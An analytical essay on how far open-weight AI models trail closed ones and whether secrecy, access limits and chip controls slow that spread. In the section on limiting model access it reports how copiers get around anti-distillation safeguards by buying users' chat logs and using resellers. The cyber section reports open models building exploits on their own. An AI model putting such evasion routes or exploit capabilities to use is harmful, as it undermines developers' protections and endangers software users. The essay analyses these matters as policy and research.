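Most published estimates of how far open AI lags behind closed AI compare whole models, not single techniques. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's score. But a score depends on computing power and training data as well as technique, so these estimates measure the spread of techniques only indirectly.

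DeepSeek, for example, took 8½ months to equal o1 on a combined score, and about half of that time came after it had published its own method.

The gap between two models can also be small despite a large difference in resources. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open model that scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 almost six months earlier, but it was trained with roughly 11 times as much compute, though Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot must have made up most of the difference with better techniques, better data or other models' outputs, but the scores can't show which.

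### Looking back from the best open model

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. To find the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and looks for the last day when the closed frontier was no better. If *O(t)* is the best open score on day *t* and *C(s)* is the best closed score on day *s*, the lag is

$$L(t)=t-\max\{\,s : C(s)\le O(t)\,\}$$

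Epoch AI uses a looser version of this rule because the scores are uncertain. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag from January to late May 2026 was four months by the looser rule, and six months if the open model's score had to be strictly higher.

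The average gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so open models may seem closer when the gap is given as six months than when it is given in points.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The rise to four months could easily be noise, and the method also changed from averaging the lag over different scores to averaging it over days.

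The gap also varies a lot around the average. It took about 14 months for an open model, DeepSeek-V2, to catch up with GPT-4. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, and there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

The lag grows every day until the next open release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and counted the days since a closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

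### Counting thresholds

A 2026 study measures the gap separately on each of 17 benchmarks, 9 with public questions and 8 with private ones. On most of them, it sets a threshold at every five percentage points. It then measures the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. From about 110 such gaps, the study estimates that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

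Suppose the threshold is 150 points on Epoch AI's scale. GPT-5 reached it on 7 August 2025. GLM-5.1, an open model from Z.ai, missed it by 0.06 points on 7 April 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it with 151.6 on 20 April, so the gap is 8.4 months. Epoch AI's strict look-back rule gives only about five months for that release, because it counts from 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to outscore Kimi K2.6.

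Analysts can date this 8.4-month gap in two ways. A forward-looking analysis dates it to August 2025 and measures how long open developers took to catch up with GPT-5. A backward-looking analysis dates it to April 2026 and measures how long the gap had lasted when Kimi K2.6 closed it.

Nobody can yet say how long open models will take to match the most recent closed ones, although this forward-looking question is usually the more interesting one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex passed 155 points on 5 February 2026, and no open model had done so by 28 May. By then the gap had lasted 3.7 months, and its final length was unknown. Leaving out unfinished gaps would make a forward-looking average too short, just as leaving out techniques that nobody has copied yet makes the average copying time too short.

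For this reason, the threshold study looks backward and uses only gaps that have closed, which allows a fair comparison between 2026 and earlier years. It still leaves out abilities that open models never acquire.

### Public and private tests

The most likely explanation for the longer lag on private benchmarks is that developers of open models train more heavily for the public ones. They may accidentally leave test questions in the training data, or train their models on tasks very similar to the test. Epoch AI also warns that its four-month estimate may be too low for this reason.

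But some of the difference may come from how evaluators run the private tests. To keep the questions secret, several avoid sending them to Chinese developers and use other companies' servers instead. Faulty software on those servers can lower an open model's score. Closed developers may also have had an advantage on some supposedly private tests, since OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems.

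Selecting the data also involved judgement. Few benchmarks include every important model, so the first model recorded passing a threshold may not have been the first to do so. Claude Opus 4.7 decided which crossings were plausible enough to keep, and the researchers overruled it in several cases, always to keep crossings it had excluded. They published the data and code, so others can check those decisions.

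The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a long lag, putting the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI tested the model, released in April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five areas and found it about level with GPT-5, released the previous August, according to Digital Today.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

Cloutier and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, think it is a mistake to measure the whole period with one set of benchmarks. Developers improve on a test until nearly every good model does well, and then it no longer shows which are better. They divide the history into three eras, each with its own tests.

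Within an era, the best result on each test counts as 100 points. If the best model gets 80% on a test, for example, a model that gets 40% receives 50 points. A model's combined score is its average over the tests. The lag is the time between the closed model that opened the era and the first open model to reach its combined score.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
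| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Almost 20 months |
| Reasoning | o1, September 2024 | R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

(The first interval counts from ChatGPT's launch. Programmers got GPT-3.5 Turbo three months later, which would make it about 17 months.)

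Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Of the methods here, theirs comes closest to measuring how long a technique takes to spread, at least for reasoning, because they count from the first reasoning model. For the agentic era, which has no such starting point, they chose Opus 4.5 because experts found it reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better on their tests.

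The first interval is the least certain. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V2 had caught up with GPT-4 by May 2024, two months before any open model matched the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo by SemiAnalysis's account. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question asked. On the day of its release, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the frontier by Epoch AI's measure and 71 days behind by Raschka's, while SemiAnalysis counts it as the first open model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, after 20 months.

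Choosing a different closed model from the same era changes the trend. SemiAnalysis counts DeepSeek V3 as having matched GPT-4o in December 2024, 7.5 months after GPT-4o's release. If the series began with that pair, the gaps would be 7.5 months, then 8.5, then 4.8 or 6.

### Cyber skills

Lags in cyber skills matter because defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good open model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested both kinds of model, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

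AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the model had five attempts at each. The second used simulated networks, which the model had to attack from start to finish. Attacking one of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open model | Narrow tasks | Simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
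| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The longer lag on the simulated attack may mean that open models are worse at keeping going through long tasks, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than measured.

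AISI cautioned that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. In September, Anthropic claimed that an open model had come close to one of them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's latest open model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of open models. The finding also doesn't show that the two models are equally good at building exploits.

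Other estimates fall within AISI's range. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. Lyptus Research compared models by how long the tasks they complete take human experts, and found a lag of about 5.7 months (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

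Epoch AI found that open models lag by about seven months at reasoning from photos about how to assemble IKEA furniture, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*. So cyber skills are not the only ones with a lag longer than the four months on Epoch AI's general index.

### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

SemiAnalysis says the catch-up time is halving with each era, while the threshold study finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Their estimates for 2026 are still close, at 4.8 and 6 months from SemiAnalysis and 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks from the threshold study.

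The estimates disagree mainly about R1. The threshold study recorded a gap of about 4.3 months, dated to January 2025, when R1 passed a threshold that o1-preview had been the first to pass. SemiAnalysis instead measured the gap up to May, when R1-0528 matched o1, which gives 8.5 months. The later figures look like a widening gap if the starting point is 4.3 months, but like rapid progress by open models if it is 8.5 months.

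The choice of benchmarks alone can determine whether open models' lag appears to be shrinking or flat. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index. That lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and the line projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take the projection very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on another Artificial Analysis index.

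Mozilla's reports on open AI contain evidence both that the gap is widening and that it is shrinking. The July 2026 edition reports that closed models' lead fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then widened to 3.3 (Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*). The September edition estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also calculates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would mean the gap is shrinking (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

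Open models could be matching closed models' scores sooner partly because their developers have become better at preparing for public benchmarks. If so, SemiAnalysis's trend overstates how much open models are catching up in ordinary work. Cloutier and colleagues chose newer tests for the agentic era to limit memorisation, but they admit that developers can build training tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. They say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

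This explanation doesn't fit the threshold study's trend, because better preparation for public tests should have shrunk the gap on those tests. Instead that gap grew, as did the gap on private tests. The two groups of tests share no benchmarks, which makes the growth more credible. Still, developers supplied some of the early scores, and the low point depends heavily on R1.

SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in its forecast. The article repeatedly advertises the firm's paid model of OpenAI's and Anthropic's finances, and a simple pattern such as halving helps sell a forecast. This is no reason to reject the scores, most of which the firm says it measured itself, but only subscribers can see and check its projection of the trend.

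Four to six months is a reasonable estimate of the lag on public tests in 2026, since several methods give similar results. The evidence that the lag is shrinking or growing is much weaker. SemiAnalysis's finding that it halved rests on only three eras, and the threshold study measures growth from one exceptional release.

### What release dates leave out

None of these methods counts the time a developer has a model before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Adding that to the 14 months DeepSeek-V2 took to catch up gives a lead of about 21 months.

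Cloutier and colleagues use the same figure to defend their trend against the possible objection that open models might now catch up faster because OpenAI and Anthropic spend longer on safety testing before release. They assume Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it waited only 114 days before releasing Fable, about half as long as OpenAI waited with GPT-4. Two models are too few to show whether private leads are getting shorter, and developers don't announce the models they never release, so the comparison leaves those out.

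The date of an open release can also be misleading, because many people can't run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. On the index in Mozilla's September report, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. Customers can pay a hosting company to run Kimi K3, but someone who needs to run a model privately on one machine is further behind than the headline figures suggest.

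## Can developers and governments slow the spread?

Open models are about four to six months behind closed ones on public tests, and developers of closed models and the US government have tried to widen that gap. Developers can keep a method out of their papers, tell fewer employees about it, or limit who can use the model. Governments can restrict a rival's access to chips. Most of these measures are hard to judge, because nobody knows how fast a technique would have spread without them.

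### Withholding the method

The clearest measurement of how long withholding details delays competitors comes from DeepSeek, although it published more than most of its competitors. Its first report on R1 left out the looser clipping limit and other training settings. ByteDance and Tsinghua University worked out their own fixes and beat DeepSeek's result with the same base model within eight weeks of R1's release. The missing settings therefore delayed a well-equipped competitor by at most eight weeks, though that competitor also had to pay for the experiments.

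Secrecy slows a competitor most when the method is the only thing it lacks. Publishing a method doesn't guarantee that it spreads quickly, since open RLHF chatbots took 14 months to appear after the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, yet DeepSeek released R1 only 130 days after o1-preview. Even with OpenAI's full method, DeepSeek would have needed part of that time for data, experiments and training.

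A developer can also publish late. Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying some of its papers in 2025 for competitive reasons, but nobody appears to have measured the effect on other companies. RoseTTAFold had come close to AlphaFold 2's performance by the time DeepMind published the details, which suggests that a delay may give only limited protection. A delay probably protects a hidden training trick better, because outsiders don't know to look for it.

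### RAND's five security levels

Employees know a method even if their company never publishes it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security for algorithmic insights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and is meant to stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with a few days and $1,000 | Intrusion detection, private AI systems for internal tests | Minimal |
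| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Low |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disgruntled employee | Formal compartments with code names, no personal devices | Noticeably less flexible work |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's support | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, strict travel rules | Likely to change how the whole company works |
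| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's support | No remote work, housing on site, no one in more than one top compartment | Severe, with no exceptions even when systems fail |

A compartment is a group of people and computer systems that share one set of secrets. For example, one team might know how a company chooses its training problems and another how it calculates rewards, with neither able to open the other's files. RAND's researchers treat compartments as the main way to protect insights, but they hinder research. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and the top level's rule against working in two compartments would prevent that.

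The report describes these drawbacks but doesn't estimate how many months of progress a company would lose. The experts RAND consulted broadly accepted that the higher levels were expensive and necessary against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether protecting a company's secrets was worth the disruption.

An internal coding assistant with access to most of a company's code might also reveal a secret to an employee outside the compartment. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Google's engineers use an internal assistant trained on proprietary data. RAND's fourth security level bans code assistants that run on outside servers, and its second already calls for control over which insights go into training data.

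Short ideas are especially hard to contain. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so copying them over a 100-megabit connection would take about 35 hours, and a company can keep such a file on guarded servers. But the central idea of GRPO, comparing each attempt with the average of its group, fits in one sentence, so an employee can reveal it in conversation or a visitor can read it off a screen. The same idea may also appear in code, slides and chat messages, so securing only one of them would not contain it.

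Telling fewer people does help. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of letting it out in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

$$1-0.99^{\,n}$$

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, a leak is almost certain with 1,000 people, but the chance is about 33% with 40. The 1% is invented, but the group sizes are realistic. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets. He thought only dozens at any one company needed the key details of a given breakthrough.

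Aschenbrenner's best evidence that compartmentalizing information can work comes from quantitative trading firms. People in the industry told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep theirs. But trading firms don't sell their strategies to the public. AI developers do sell access to their models, so compartmentalizing can hide how a model works but not what it does. Anyone could pay to use o1 and see what reasoning training had achieved.

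Nobody has published a comparable test at an AI company. AI Frontiers reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. Google has said that Gemini 2.5 is in line with the second level of RAND's earlier scale for protecting weights.

### Limiting who can use a model

If a company doesn't let the public use a model, competitors can't easily train on its answers. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in 2026, although, as Buck and Anders note, it published test results a month after its staff began using the model. By Anthropic's account, the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself five months after Mythos Preview could. That lag is within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for cyber skills, which AISI based on closed models on general sale.

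OpenAI also kept its gold-medal mathematics model private. DeepSeekMath-V2 came out 131 days after OpenAI announced the result, almost exactly as long as R1 took to follow o1-preview. Both companies had told competitors what was possible, and neither case suggests that limiting access made the lag longer. These are only two cases, though, and each concerns one kind of skill.

Developers can also sell access to a model while trying to stop customers from copying it. Anthropic summarises Claude's reasoning, bans suspicious accounts and blocks some organisations' internet addresses, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a newer safeguard that limits customers' ability to edit the earlier part of a conversation, which makes the reasoning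 harder to extract. But copiers can buy logs of legitimate users' conversations with Claude or ChatGPT, and resellers help them get around regional blocks.

The best evidence that such safeguards slow anyone down comes from two people familiar with Z.AI's plans, who said the company had meant to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. The model wasn't out by the 26th, and one of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)).

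The delay from the safeguards may be short, since the same person said Z.AI had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year. Meanwhile, on 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, matches models about three or four times as large. Moonshot denies that distillation caused the improvements in Kimi K3 and credits changes to its architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

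### Threats and talks

The US government spent much of 2026 threatening Chinese developers without carrying out the threats. Its main threat was to add them to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology and are usually refused one. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

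In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, according to The Straits Times. The Chengdu talks that month had brought no firm commitments from China. By mid-October the US had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. China had promised countermeasures if the US used the accusations to hold back the Chinese AI industry.

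Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When they met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Nothing announced at the summit appears to commit China to act against distillation, and the two countries still disagreed about chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

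Since the summit, the US has added the data-centre company Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List for suspected diversion of AI chips to China, not for copying models (Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

### The November chip rule

The US did take a stronger measure on the day the presidents met. A new Commerce Department rule restricts the large overseas data centres that rent advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Under guidance from 1 December, some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case. According to an unnamed source, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

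Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on computing power would mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models. He said safeguards against distillation would more immediately affect the further training that developers do between flagships. If he is right, chip controls are poorly suited to stopping enhancement techniques, which need comparatively little computing power.

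A Chinese developer could repeat the final training of DeepSeek's R1 without reaching the rule's threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule covers data centres providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US government measure of chip power, to companies based in China and certain other countries. An Nvidia H800 counts for nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of these chips. DeepSeek used 512 to train R1 from its base model. A developer would need far more chips to train a new base model and run all the experiments that come before a successful run.

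The rule also formally cancelled an earlier export control on model weights, which the administration had already said it wouldn't enforce.

### China's draft rules and Congress

China may also restrict the spread of techniques. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export-control list, banning exports of 14 and requiring licences for the other 26. Companies have to register exports of all 40 while the draft is under discussion (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)). It isn't yet clear what counts as exporting an AI model. If the final rules cover open weights or technical reports, they could slow the spread more than anything the US has tried, since outsiders learned a working recipe for reasoning models from DeepSeek. Such rules would also affect American companies such as the maker of the coding tool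 Cursor, which built its main model on one of Moonshot's, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

The US Congress had not passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by mid-November. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports the bill and also calls for Entity List sanctions, to give American developers more time to make their models safe. A second bill, introduced in October, would have NIST, a government standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). Members of both parties are also pushing for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

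### Is secrecy worth the cost?

Aschenbrenner made the strongest case for secrecy in 2024. He expected better algorithms to cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year, or by half a power of ten. On that trend, a lead of *t* years in algorithms is worth

$$10^{\,0.5t}$$

times as much computing power. A two-year lead would be worth 10 times as much and a four-year lead 100 times, with enhancement techniques adding to both. Chip controls, by his estimate, raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. He warned that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security, and he named reinforcement learning as a likely source of them.

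Chinese developers did get reasoning reinforcement learning well within that time, but there is no public evidence that they stole it. DeepSeek already had its own algorithm, and everyone knew from OpenAI's announcement that large-scale training of this kind worked. Better security might have kept OpenAI's exact recipe from leaking. To hide that the training worked, OpenAI would also have had to avoid announcing or selling o1.

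The measured gaps are also much smaller than the leads he hoped to protect. By his formula, a lead of four to six months is equivalent to only about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much computing. This could be an underestimate, because the gap between whole models isn't the same as the gap in algorithms. Buck and Anders point out that open developers have probably used a lot of distillation, which makes their own methods look more advanced than they are.

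Aschenbrenner also addressed the objection that security slows research, arguing that keeping a national lead while working at 90% of full speed was clearly better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. But this compares perfect security with none. A company that works 10% slower for two years loses 2.4 months of progress, so it comes out ahead only if it gains more than that from secrecy. Aschenbrenner recognised that a company that accepted the slowdown could lose ground to its competitors, even if the country would benefit from every company accepting it. He wanted the government involved because he thought only it had the expertise and legal powers to protect secrets from a determined state. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, whereas one or two months would not.

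His historical example is nuclear fission research, which the physicist Leo Szilard campaigned to keep secret in 1939 and 1940. Secrecy went against the instincts of most of his colleagues, but they eventually accepted it. They were withholding laboratory measurements, though, and had no product on the market for competitors to study.

Sceptics object that the secrets aren't worth much and that outsiders need some of them. Buck doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", because open models are so close to theirs. For safety research, he would like to know more about how they train reasoning models, including whether training on final answers changes what a model writes in its chain of thought. If it does, the chain of thought may be a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. A company could share findings like this without publishing its whole recipe, but the details of safety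 training and reasoning training overlap.

AI Frontiers warns that the public and policymakers don't know what the most capable models can do while companies use them only internally. It says companies should not publish their methods, but calls for much stronger security and more disclosure to the government. It also suggests that security firms could use a new model in the months before its release to find and fix software flaws. Holding a model back could therefore be worthwhile even if competitors catch up just as fast.

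California already requires companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally, and a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for giving the US government early access to new models. A bill introduced in November would make government reviews mandatory (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

Buck expects competition to keep companies releasing models quickly in the near term. But if one company gets well ahead because its AI systems speed up its own research, it will be under less pressure to release new models. It could keep its best models for internal use, and outsiders might stop hearing the gossip that reaches them now. Being two months behind would also mean missing much more than it does today, and the public might learn of important decisions too late to influence them.
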